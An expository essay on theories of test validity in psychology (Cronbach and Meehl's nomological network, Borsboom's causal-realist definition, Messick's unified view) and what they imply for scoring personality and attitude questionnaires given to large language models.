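# Causal and Unified Views of Test Validity, Applied to Language Models

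## What is being claimed when a test is called valid?

In psychology, a valid test is one that measures what its makers say it measures. *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) quotes a version of this definition from 1927, but psychologists still disagree about what it implies. This disagreement also matters for artificial intelligence because researchers now give personality questionnaires and attitude scales to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and report the scores as the models' personalities or values.

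The Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire of sixty items, asks people how far they agree with the sentence "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". A woman who ticks "agree a little" may be remembering repairs she has improvised, comparing herself with a less inventive colleague, or trying to make a good impression. The psychologists who wrote the item assume that, over many respondents, real differences in inventiveness account for a good part of the differences in answers. Now suppose a language model receives the same sentence with five lettered options and returns D, the letter for "agree a little". This is evidence that the model makes D a likely continuation of that text. Whether it is also evidence of inventiveness, or of any lasting property of the model, depends on what produced the answer.

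### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and after each round an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more deliberately chosen body of material. One common kind of fine-tuning rewards answers that human annotators prefer.

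The weights don't change when someone uses the finished model. The prompt consists of the user's text and any standing instructions from the developer. Software splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model uses them to compute, layer by layer, intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every prompt. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. Sampling means drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and at 1.0 it uses the model's probabilities unaltered. Researchers can change the weights by fine-tuning, or add a chosen vector to the activations during a run, which is called activation steering.

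Sampling can make a model answer the same item differently on two occasions with no change in its weights. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, notes that temperature zero gives near-perfect repeatability but may also be the setting least like ordinary use. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) samples at temperature 1.0 because models answer the public at that setting and because reliability statistics require variation between repetitions.

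A test can also be repeated more cleanly with a language model than it ever can with people. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical theory of testing, relies on imaginary repetitions of a test in which the respondent remembers nothing of the earlier rounds. In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom recalls a teacher who introduced the idea by saying he was going to brainwash people between sessions. With a language model, opening a new conversation removes the memory of earlier rounds.

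### Scores that repeat and scores that mean something

A test is a set of questions or tasks with a rule that turns the responses into a number, called the score. The attribute is the property the test is meant to measure, such as extraversion or willingness to take risks. A construct is the theoretical concept psychologists use to describe an attribute. A construct can be clear even if nothing real corresponds to it. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, could define phlogiston, but it did not exist. Hathcoat quotes the American psychologist Samuel Messick, who allowed that some useful constructs in psychology may also have "no counterpart in reality" and that some real traits may not yet have a construct.

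Reliability is consistency. A questionnaire has test–retest reliability if respondents get similar scores when they retake it later, parallel-forms reliability if an equivalent wording or format gives similar results, and internal consistency if its items agree with one another. Internal consistency is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. Lin reports that the Big Five Inventory-2 has retest correlations of .76 to .84 over eight weeks in people.

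Language models do well on some of these counts and badly on others. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found high retest correlations for most models in both English and Chinese, with GPT-5.4 among the steadiest. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, single items repeated after about eight months correlated with the first answers at .56 on average, compared with .53 for duplicates within one run, so the passage of time added almost no noise beyond that of sampling. This kind of retest is narrower than a retest of a person, whose mood and circumstances also change. For that reason, *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which only redrew the answers of 500 simulated respondents, avoids the term "test–retest".

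Changes of format reduce consistency more. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of the answer options on tests of sexism, racism and morality. The share of consistent answers fell as low as .28 for Llama 3.1 8B on the racism scale and .19 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the sexism scale. Both are small models from 2024, but an effect that large means that the order of the options determined many of the answers.

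A test can be perfectly consistent without being valid. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, gives the example of using hair length to measure intelligence. Repeated measurements would agree, and studies would consistently find a difference between women and men, but hair length does not measure intelligence. An unreliable test, however, cannot show much validity, because random error weakens its correlations with other variables. These observed correlations cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so for a questionnaire with a reliability of .40, the maximum is √.40, or about .63.

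Research on language models offers a case similar to the hair-length one. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models thirty times. The scale for guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, had an alpha of .936. Human raters also judged the models' guardedness from samples of their writing, and the scale's correlation with those ratings was −.14. With only 25 models, the 95% interval is wide (−.49 to .16), but the raters agreed with each other well enough for a strong relation to have shown up. The scale gives consistent scores, but it is hard to believe that they measure caution.

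### The measurement equation

Psychometricians, who study the statistics of testing, usually express the link between an attribute and an answer like this:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the answer to item i, coded as a number. The latent variable ξ is an unobserved quantity that is, in the model, the source of what the answers have in common. The intercept αᵢ is the expected answer when ξ is zero, the loading λᵢ is the change in the expected answer for each unit of ξ, and εᵢ is error, meaning everything else that affected the answer. Because ξ is unobserved, nobody can check the equation on one item, but over many items it has consequences that data can contradict. In the standard model the answers correlate only because they share ξ, so they should be uncorrelated among respondents with the same value of ξ.

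Explaining responses to a personality item often requires several latent variables. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares how the "inventive" item loads on the Big Five dimensions for people and for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Dimension | 470 people | GPT-4, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | .60 | .25 |
| Conscientiousness | .04 | −.21 |
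| Extraversion | .09 | −.11 |
| Agreeableness | −.03 | −.03 |
| Neuroticism | .22 | .24 |

People who are one standard deviation higher in open-mindedness give answers that are .60 of a standard deviation higher on average. Squaring this loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the dimension accounts for, which is 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4. Sühr and colleagues treat this difference as a failure of measurement invariance, the requirement that respondents at the same level of an attribute should have the same distribution of answers whichever group they come from. Without measurement invariance, a model's score cannot be interpreted the way a person's score is.

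One weakness of the comparison is that the left-hand column describes differences among 470 people, while the right-hand column describes differences among 100 runs of one model. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, stress that a model of differences between people implies nothing about variation within one person. If one woman answered repeatedly, with her memory wiped each time, her answers might not show the human loadings either. Eighteen of the sixty items also dropped out because GPT-4 never varied its answer to them. Sühr and colleagues grant that treating a model as a population is open to dispute, and add that other ways of generating variation, such as assigning the model different personas, did not produce invariance. The result is good reason not to interpret a model's answers using the human scoring key, but it leaves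 open whether models have some attribute of their own that the item measures.

### Causes and composites

The equation puts the latent variable on the right-hand side, as the thing that explains the answers. Psychometricians call this a reflective model. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate it with dominance: a dominant person is more inclined to agree that she would make a good military leader and that she tries to control others, and agrees because she is dominant. In a formative model the dependence runs the other way:

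η = τ + γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + … + δ

In a formative model, the latent variable η is a weighted sum of the indicators y, with weights γ, plus a constant τ and a residual δ. Socioeconomic status is the standard example. Researchers compute it from income, education and neighbourhood, and a pay rise increases a person's status, but an increase in status doesn't cause a pay rise. An intervention that raises a reflective latent variable should change all its items, each in proportion to its loading, whereas raising one indicator of a formative variable changes the total but may leave the other indicators unchanged.

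A good statistical fit does not show which model is right, or whether any latent variable exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher treated the tosses as item responses. The data fitted a standard latent variable model perfectly, though there is no coin-tossing ability. They also note that five continuous personality factors cannot be distinguished from six discrete personality types using the correlations that factor analysis relies on.

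Even if the answers do have a common cause, it may not be the attribute the test is meant to measure. Lin describes models that agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts, apparently because training has rewarded agreement. A habit of agreeing makes answers to items worded in the same direction correlate, just as extraversion would. Psychologists use the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for differences in scores that come from something other than the intended attribute.

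### Cronbach and Meehl's network

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the starting point for both modern views of validity. Until then, researchers usually validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an outcome that people already accepted, or by showing that its items sampled an agreed body of content. These methods work for a typing test, but anxiety and intelligence have no agreed criterion, and any candidate, such as a psychiatrist's rating, itself needs validating. Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for these cases.

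Their example is a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Predicting sweating from X requires no interpretation of this figure, but treating the figure as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety does. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat when they fail. The investigator therefore looks for more evidence and finds that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, that average scores are highest in patients with anxiety states, and that X is almost unrelated to social class or vocational aims. This is the pattern we would expect if X measured anxiety rather than ambition.

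The theory that generates such expectations is called the nomological network, from the Greek *nomos*, law. It consists of the laws, exact or statistical, that relate constructs to observations and to other constructs, and some of these laws must involve observable facts. For Cronbach and Meehl, saying what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs, so a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network and becomes more precisely defined as the network develops. They therefore speak of a test's degree of validity. They also accept experimental evidence as well as correlations, and consider a retest after an experimental intervention better evidence than a retest after ordinary life events.

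Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked eleven language models about a specific behaviour and then tested that behaviour in the same conversation. On three tasks, covering risk-taking, honesty about confidence and yielding to social pressure, answers and behaviour correlated at .40 on average, about the same as people's stated intentions correlate with their behaviour. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. Under the network approach, the .40 would count in favour of the specific questions. But the models' earlier answers were still in the prompt while they did the tasks, and when the researchers moved questions and tasks into separate conversations, the correlation for yielding to social pressure collapsed. On that task, the correlation had come more from the text of the earlier answers than from any stable disposition.

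### Test or interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect to find "reflected in test performance". This definition does not separate the concept from the property it describes. Schimmack reads it as plainly reflective, meaning that a construct is a latent variable reflected in scores. Hathcoat reads Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network as a way to give psychological terms meaning without requiring that they refer to anything real. The paper gives some support to each reading, and the two later views develop its ideas in opposite directions.

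The causal-realist view comes from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004). On this view, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A network of correlations can be evidence of this causal relation, but it is the relation itself that makes the test valid.

In the unified view, which Messick set out most fully in 1989, validity is a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation and use of test scores. The judgment takes into account the consequences of using the scores, is a matter of degree, and can be revised as evidence accumulates.

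Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh treat validity as a property of the test, which either has it or lacks it for a given attribute. They separate this from the work of finding out whether a test is valid, called validation, and from the ethics of using scores. For Messick, validity belongs to what people conclude from the scores and do with them, so the same scores can support one interpretation but not another. Some philosophers still prefer the nomological network. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends it for language models because it does not require their capabilities to exist as inner causes.

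When a model answers D to the "inventive" item, a causal realist asks whether something in the model varies with inventiveness and causes that answer. A follower of Messick first asks what someone wants to conclude from the answer. The conclusion "this model tends to describe itself as inventive" needs little more than repeated sampling under varied wording, while "this model will find clever solutions" needs evidence from its performance on tasks.

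## What does the causal-realist view require of a test?

Borsboom and colleagues set two conditions for a valid test: the attribute must exist, and variation in it must cause variation in the scores. An IQ test is a valid test of intelligence if people really differ in intelligence and those differences affect their scores. If intelligence doesn't exist, the test has nothing to measure, and if it exists but doesn't affect the scores, the test measures something else or nothing at all.

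Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh had first tried to define validity without mentioning causes. In *Validity and Truth*, they called a test valid for an attribute when the sentence "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true. This is hard to disagree with, but it depends on what "measure" means, and theories of measurement define the word differently. In the strictest theory, numbers have to reproduce relations that researchers can observe directly among people. IQ scores don't, because two people with different patterns of right and wrong answers can get the same score, so under that theory IQ tests measure nothing. In classical test theory, a person's true score is their average score over endless repetitions of the test, and every test measures its own true scores perfectly. The three concluded that the meaning of validity depends partly on which theory one chooses, but Borsboom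 withdrew that conclusion in the preface to his thesis. The causal condition removes the need to choose a theory, because it counts a test as measuring an attribute if the scores respond to that attribute.

### Validity and validation

The thesis argues for the definition mostly by contrasting it with what other theorists had written. Borsboom thinks the literature on validity had answered an ontological question, about what exists, with epistemological material, about how anyone can find out. Scientists measure length, blood pressure and intelligence with different methods and styles of evidence, and these procedures share only the assumption that the attribute plays a causal role in producing the reading.

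Borsboom therefore compares validity to truth, and validation to the testing of theories. When psychologists ask people whether a test looks suitable, or check whether it predicts something useful, they are doing validation. He considers it a mistake to classify these activities as kinds of validity, as the traditional labels "face validity" and "predictive validity" do. His view implies that a test can be valid before anyone has evidence for it. For example, a thermometer is valid for temperature even if its user has never heard of temperature. His view also implies that a test with excellent evidence behind it can still be invalid.

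Most theorists since Cronbach and Meehl have held that only interpretations of scores can be valid, because a test is not itself a claim. Borsboom replies with a one-item test, "write down a number between 70 and 130", and interprets its scores as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence supports this interpretation, since the numbers don't correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. The interpretation is therefore valid even though the test isn't. A defender could say that only interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute" should count. Borsboom answers that a valid interpretation would then just be a true one, so the question is again whether the test measures the attribute.

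This answer works against anyone who uses "valid" to mean that an interpretation is true. It is weaker against someone who means that the evidence supports the interpretation well, since people can have good evidence for something false. Borsboom agrees that such support and the ethics of test use both matter, but he objects to calling either of them "validity".

### Reference and correlation

Borsboom argues that validity is about reference. He uses the old example of "the morning star" and "the evening star", which differ in meaning but refer to the same planet, Venus. Suppose a nomological network contains only two relations for intelligence: more intelligent people know more and commit fewer crimes. An IQ test that correlates .5 with a test of general knowledge and −.4 with months spent in prison fits this network, but a record of years of schooling might fit it just as well. Borsboom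 doubts that any psychological theory is detailed enough to single out one attribute by its relations in such a network. He also can't see how a test could measure the attitude towards nuclear energy if attitudes do not exist.

Judging validity by correlation gives the wrong answer in some simple cases. Height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, but weighing people doesn't measure their height. The loudness of thunder may correlate almost perfectly with the brightness of the lightning, because both depend on the electrical discharge and its distance, but a valid measure of one is still not a measure of the other. Correlation can also miss a valid measure. If a metre stick is applied to a hundred rods of equal length, its readings don't correlate with length, because length doesn't vary, yet the stick measures every rod correctly. The causal condition handles this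 case because it concerns only what would happen to the readings if the lengths differed.

Borsboom argues that a causal relation either exists or doesn't, whereas correlations come in degrees. He concludes that validity is all-or-none, which contradicts Cronbach and Meehl and nearly everyone after them. He also rejects the rule that a test's validity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, because that limit applies to how well scores can predict other variables, and the right attribute may still affect scores on a very noisy test. He questions whether tests can be ranked by degree of validity, asking how anyone would compare an intelligence test that is precise but biased against women with one that is less precise but unbiased.

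### Two tests with the same correlation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that separates observing a value from setting it. If A is the attribute and X the test score, E(X | A = a) is the expected score of people who happen to be at level a, and E(X | do(A = a)) is the expected score if someone intervened to put A at that level. The causal condition then says that, for at least one pair of values a and b,

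E(X | do(A = a)) ≠ E(X | do(A = b))

Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, states a stronger requirement for the reflective measurement equation. The expected score must equal the item's loading multiplied by the attribute's value, whether that value is observed or set. A test can satisfy the weaker inequality but fail this equality if, for instance, something else affects both the attribute and the score.

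Consider two invented tests of willingness to take risks. In the first, people choose between a certain sum of money and a gamble. In the second, they say which items of current slang they recognise. Suppose that young people take more risks and know more slang, and that neither risk-taking nor slang affects the other. Let C stand for youthfulness, and scale every variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

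A = 0.71C + u

X₁ = 0.5A + e₁

X₂ = 0.71C + e₂

The terms u, e₁ and e₂ are independent, normally distributed influences. The gambling test X₁ correlates .50 with the attribute because the attribute affects it. The slang test X₂ also correlates .50 with the attribute, but only because youth raises both the attribute and the slang score (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ .50).

| | Gambling test | Slang test |
|---|---|---|
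| Correlation with risk-taking | .50 | .50 |
| Expected score of people observed at A = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected score after setting A to 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected score after setting A to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joint distribution of attribute and score does not distinguish the two tests. A researcher who suspected that age was a common cause could compare people born in the same year, and the slang test's correlation with the attribute would vanish. But that comparison depends on having thought of age, and it settles the matter only if there is no other common cause. Only an intervention that sets the attribute directly can separate the tests without further assumptions, because it removes the influence of all the attribute's earlier causes, including those nobody has thought of.

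The intervention has to change the attribute and nothing else that affects the score. If a researcher raised risk-taking by recruiting younger people, a sample one standard deviation younger would score 0.71 higher on the slang test but only about 0.35 higher on the gambling test. The slang test, which is invalid, would then seem twice as sensitive as the valid gambling test.

Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, rejects measurement through a common cause for a related reason. The score doesn't track changes in the attribute that come from something other than the common cause. If a group of forty-year-olds took up risky sports after a change in their insurance, their slang scores would stay the same. Eronen also counts an attribute as a cause if it changes any part of an outcome's probability distribution, while the formula above covers only the average. The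 difference matters for language models because their answer to an item is a distribution over the options. An attribute that made a model's answers more erratic without shifting their average would be a cause under Eronen's account, although it fails the inequality.

Borsboom's definition doesn't require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention. Whether the attribute causes the scores is a fact about the world, and Borsboom insists in his thesis that a causal relation may hold even where experimental control is impossible.

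### Differences between people and causes within a person

Suppose a latent variable model gives people at John's level of intelligence a .70 probability of answering an item correctly. This could mean that John would answer correctly 70% of the time if he repeated the item with his memory wiped before each attempt. It could also mean that 70% of the people at his level always answer correctly and 30% never do. In their 2003 article, Borsboom and colleagues point out that the usual data, from many people tested once each, cannot distinguish these readings. The first reading requires an assumption that doesn't follow from the rest of the model, called local homogeneity, which is that the model has the same form within each person as between people.

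The article applies this to the idea that a less intelligent Einstein would have done worse on an IQ test. The data behind this idea compare different people, so they support only the conclusion that someone less intelligent, tested in his place, would probably have scored lower. They don't support a claim about something at work in Einstein's mind, which is what the idea sounds like, and a thousand successful replications of the model would not change this.

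For height, a change within one person is equivalent to a difference between two people. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could in ordinary shoes. Nobody has shown this equivalence for intelligence. In the thesis, Borsboom imagines Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Einstein reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, remembers Fibonacci and writes 13. This explanation uses perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence as a dimension on which people differ.

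Borsboom also describes simulations in which Peter Molenaar and colleagues gave each artificial person a different latent structure, with one factor for some and two or more for others. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between these people very well. A model can therefore fit the differences between people well even if they share no internal structure.

This seems to undermine the causal definition, but Borsboom believes the definition does not need causes inside individuals. In his view, validity requires only that differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores. Weinberger objected that in Pearl's framework a cause in a population must also be a cause in some of its members. Borsboom replies that a position on a latent variable is purely relative. If John scores 1 on general intelligence, 84% of the population is below him. An intervention could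 reduce his score to 0 by changing John, or by leaving him alone and raising the population's average by one standard deviation. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey after the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, and he would have lost it if someone else had cycled faster.

The reply shows that a purely between-person reading is consistent, but hard to accept. John still gets the same forty items right after everyone else has improved, and only his standing has changed. Borsboom finds the reading unsatisfying because researchers who look for genes for intelligence or test drugs for depression are clearly interested in something inside people.

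A factor that Contreras finds across 25 chatbots describes how the chatbots differ, but it may not correspond to anything that produces an individual chatbot's answers. Conversely, an experiment that alters one language model and changes its score identifies a cause within that model, but the same cause may not explain why other models' scores differ from one another.

### Too many attributes for one test

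Reading skill, motivation and dyslexia all affect scores on most written intelligence tests, so by the causal definition such a test is valid for all three. Borsboom accepts this and compares it to judging the quality of grass seed by the height of the grass. The method is valid for seed quality, but if a gardener has mown half the lawn, it is also valid for the presence of a lawnmower. To measure only one attribute, researchers have to choose a population in which the others don't vary, or prevent the others from affecting the answers. Whether they have succeeded is a question of how well the test measures the attribute, which Borsboom leaves to the statistics of precision and bias. He regards that question as meaningful only if the test measures the attribute at all.

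The position is consistent, but it makes validity a very weak requirement. For example, a test score might equal 0.1 times intelligence plus 0.7 times reading skill plus error, with the two attributes independent and all variables standardised. Intelligence would then account for 1% of the variation in scores and reading skill for 49%. On this view the test is valid for intelligence, yet anyone who used it to select the most intelligent applicants would mostly select good readers. The same problem would arise if a language model's answers to a questionnaire depended slightly on the intended attribute and heavily on the order of the options.

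*Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by holding that measurement is valid if and only if there is a causal relationship "of sufficient strength" from the attribute to the outcomes. This requirement excludes the 1% test under any reasonable threshold. It also brings back a judgment of degree, because someone must decide how strong the effect has to be, and that depends on how much error the user of the scores can tolerate. Validity can still be a yes-or-no matter once that threshold is set.

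They also separate the validity potential of a procedure from the realised validity of particular scores. An arithmetic test that is well designed to respond to differences in arithmetical skill may have validity potential, but if half of a class has seen the answers in advance, the class's scores have little realised validity. Borsboom had treated validity as a property of tests, not of scores, while allowing in passing that an attribute might affect scores in some populations and not in others. The distinction makes this exception part of the definition of validity.

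This distinction is a useful addition for anyone who gives human questionnaires to language models. Decades of research might establish a questionnaire's potential to measure an attribute in people, but a particular model's scores on a particular day would still need their own evidence. Higgins and colleagues hope the distinction will lead researchers to report such sample-specific evidence more often.

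### Composites, networks and vague concepts

Other critics find the definition too strict because it rules out any measure of a formative variable such as socioeconomic status, which doesn't cause its indicators. Borsboom answers that researchers construct an index of socioeconomic status rather than measure it. A question about annual income can be valid for annual income, but which components belong in the index is a matter of convention and usefulness.

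Researchers often derive the Big Five personality dimensions by principal component analysis, which computes each dimension as a weighted sum of the questionnaire answers. Borsboom (2006) notes that such a sum cannot cause the answers. On the causal-realist view, then, no questionnaire measures extraversion if extraversion is only such a sum.

Attributes might also be networks. In some models of mental disorder, insomnia leads to fatigue and fatigue to poor concentration, without depression as a common cause. Eronen describes a similar theory of intelligence by van der Maas and colleagues. Scores on different intelligence tests all correlate positively, which psychologists have traditionally explained by a single general factor. In the alternative theory, the correlations arise because separate cognitive abilities influence one another as a child develops. Eronen considers this theory at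 least as good an explanation, although the debate is far from over. If the network theory is right, the only way to raise general intelligence would be to raise some of the separate abilities. A causal realist can accept this, since tests of the separate abilities may be valid and the overall IQ score becomes an index.

Borsboom's realism is in one respect more relaxed than this suggests, since it allows fictional characters to be measured. He says that a researcher could measure how aggressive Donald Duck and Mickey Mouse are by counting their aggressive acts in five random minutes of film. The measurement presupposes that the characters differ in their overall level of aggression and that this difference causes the difference in the counts. This example is less convincing than the others because a character's overall level is an average over all the films, including those five minutes.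 Saying that the average causes the sample looks like the mistake that Borsboom finds in treating socioeconomic status as a cause of income.

Eronen starts from a weaker principle than Borsboom's, that a causal relationship from attribute to outcome is necessary but not sufficient for valid measurement. He argues that most psychological measurement has trouble meeting even this condition, because its concepts are vague and the brain is very complicated. For example, patients who report impaired concentration may mean that their mind goes blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off the subject. These states probably have different causes and effects, so if a questionnaire treats them as one attribute, its scores have no single cause. Factor analysis can't solve this problem, since different causal structures may fit the same data equally well.

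Eronen concludes that most psychological measurement falls short of the "hard" measurement familiar from physics and is instead "soft", meaning that people generate data by putting numbers on things. Soft measurements can still be useful, just as a barometer helps predict storms without causing them. For these he recommends a different conception of validity, which depends on evidence for a particular use and comes in degrees.

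The example of concentration is persuasive, but Eronen's general conclusion goes further than his argument. He shows that psychologists usually lack good reason to believe that the attribute causes the scores. The attribute may still cause them, and he says his condition requires only that the causal relationship exist, whether or not anyone knows what it is. On Borsboom's distinction between validity and validation, he has found a widespread failure of validation, but we still don't know how many tests are invalid.

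### Finding out how a test works

Borsboom and colleagues define validity independently of evidence, but they still give advice on how to validate a test. Contrary to common practice, they want validation research to examine how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes. A large table of correlations can suggest that something is wrong with a test, but it doesn't explain how people arrive at their answers. As examples of research that does address this, Borsboom and colleagues mention work on spatial reasoning that models the mental steps people take to solve an item, and work that sorts children into developmental stages by their patterns of answers.

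He would like most of this work to happen before a test exists. Physicists seldom face a separate validity problem because they design an instrument from an idea of how it will respond to the quantity they want to measure. Psychologists have often written or collected items first and asked afterwards what they measure. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory is an extreme case, since its developers chose items for how well they predicted psychiatric diagnoses. Choosing items for prediction conflicts with measuring a single attribute. Items that respond to the same attribute correlate with each other, so each new item adds little to a prediction. The best set of predictors contains items that are nearly unrelated, and these are likely to reflect different attributes.

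The advice is least useful in areas such as personality testing, where psychologists need it most. Borsboom grants that researchers there generally do not have "the faintest idea" of what happens between the question and the answer. Until they learn more, someone who wants to validate an extraversion questionnaire knows what evidence is required but has very little means of getting it, at least for people.

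## What does Messick's unified view require of a test?

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), does not require any one kind of evidence. Researchers who can't obtain one kind can rely more on the others, as long as they still make a convincing case for how people interpret and use the scores. Under this unified view, a psychologist can validate an extraversion questionnaire without knowing how people arrive at their answers. But the case has to cover more than a causal realist would demand, including rival explanations of the scores and what happens when people act on them.

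### One kind of validity instead of three

Cronbach and Meehl added construct validity to two older kinds of validity. Content validity depends on what the questions cover, and criterion validity depends on how well scores predict an accepted outcome. According to *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, the three together became the main model for validating tests. Messick complains that testers treated the three as substitutes, as if a test needed only one of them.

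Messick illustrated the limits of content validity in 1975 with a dictated spelling test. Experts may agree that the words are a fair sample of the curriculum, which gives the test content validity. But if a child gets most of them wrong, the conclusion that the child *cannot* spell is an interpretation of the score, and it is wrong if the child is deaf, inattentive or unwilling. Experts who look only at the list of words can't rule out these causes.

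A correlation with a criterion can be just as ambiguous, as Cronbach and Meehl showed with their example of sweating palms. In 1957, Jane Loevinger suggested that construct validity was the whole of validity from a scientific point of view. Messick developed this idea into a general framework in which content and criterion evidence are parts of the case for a construct interpretation.

Messick defines validity as an overall judgment about the interpretation and use of scores, not a property of the test, because scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the questions. Messick uses "score" for any summary of consistent performance and allows scores to describe groups, objects and institutions, so the definition is not limited to people.

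Two faults can make scores misleading. A test suffers from construct underrepresentation if it leaves out important parts of what it claims to measure, as a French exam would if it tested only grammar. It suffers from construct-irrelevant variance if its scores also depend on something it isn't meant to measure. This can make a test too hard for some people, as when a science exam uses long, difficult sentences, or too easy, as when a musician already knows the piece in a sight-reading test. Messick thinks every test has both faults to some extent, so validity is always judged by degree. The intelligence test that mostly reflected reading skill, which is valid under Borsboom's definition, would do very badly by Messick's standard.

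Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct being measured. Skill in explaining mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but Messick notes that American mathematics teachers had adopted a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes it. Test makers can therefore answer some objections about irrelevant skills by saying that their test measures a broader construct, but they would still need evidence that this construct is the one their users care about.

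### Six aspects of one placement test

Messick sorts the evidence into six aspects of construct validity. An example from Michael Kane, another American measurement theorist, can illustrate all six. A college gives its students an algebra test and uses the scores to assign them to remedial algebra or calculus.

The content aspect concerns whether the questions cover the algebra that calculus students need, in sensible proportions. Twenty questions on factoring alone would leave out too much. Even well-chosen questions may not make students use algebra, because on a multiple-choice test they can put each option into the equation and see which one works. The substantive aspect concerns evidence about how students actually solve the problems, which researchers can collect by asking students to think aloud or by recording their eye movements.

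The structural aspect is about the scoring rule. If the college adds up all the points, a student who is excellent at factoring can make up for not understanding functions. Adding points is a poor rule if calculus requires both, and a minimum score for each skill might place students better. Messick points out that Kane's analysis of the test examined seven assumptions but did not cover the choice of a total score.

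For the generalizability aspect, the college would check whether students do about equally well when the problems, the day or the marker changes, and whether scores mean the same thing for different groups of students. For the external aspect, it would compare scores with other measures. Scores should correlate strongly with other algebra tests and much less with a vocabulary test, and they should predict grades in calculus. For the consequential aspect, the college would find out whether students benefit from their placement, and whether a fault in the test puts any of them in the remedial course.

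The six are aspects of a single validity, and researchers may leave one out if they can defend the omission. Messick gives no formula for combining them, so two careful people could disagree about how valid an interpretation is given the same evidence. Researchers had relied mostly on correlations among items and between tests, but he thought they could probably learn more from changes in scores over time and after experimental treatments, and possibly most of all from studying the processes behind people's answers. Borsboom gives similar advice on validation, but he thinks the process that leads from the attribute to the answer makes a test valid, while Messick treats knowledge of that process as one very good kind of support for an interpretation.

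### The matrix of evidence and consequences

Throughout his career, Messick insisted that testers consider the ethics of using a test as well as the evidence for it. Messick (1979), in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, treated the quality of a test as a scientific question and the appropriateness of using it as an ethical one. Messick (1986), in *The Once and Future Issues of Validity*, argued that the appropriateness, meaningfulness and usefulness of inferences from scores are inseparable. His matrix, which he had introduced by 1980, keeps the two questions distinct within one concept:

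| | Interpreting the scores | Using the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity | Construct validity, relevance and utility |
| Consequences | Construct validity and value implications | Construct validity, relevance, utility, value implications and social consequences |

In the placement example, evidence for interpretation would show that the scores reflect skill in algebra. Evidence for use would also show that this skill matters in calculus, and that testing students is worth the cost compared with, say, letting them choose their own course.

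Value implications come from the words people use for a score. The college could describe a low score as "needs more algebra" or as "low mathematical ability". The second description suggests a lasting limitation that the test may not have shown. Messick also noted that psychologists could call flexibility "confusion" and rigidity "control", which would make the opposite end of the scale sound desirable. Social consequences are the effects on students and the college once it starts placing students by their scores.

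Construct validity appears in every cell because Messick thinks nobody can judge the relevance or effects of scores without knowing what the scores mean. He admits that the categories overlap. Interpreting a score is already a way of using it, for instance, and social consequences are a form of evidence. The matrix therefore works better as a reminder of what to examine than as a classification.

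### When a harm counts against validity

Messick writes that adverse consequences do not in themselves make the use of a test invalid. They count against validity if they can be traced to a source of invalidity, such as construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. If they follow from an accurate description of people, he treats them as a problem of social policy. Many summaries of his view suggest a broader rule about consequences.

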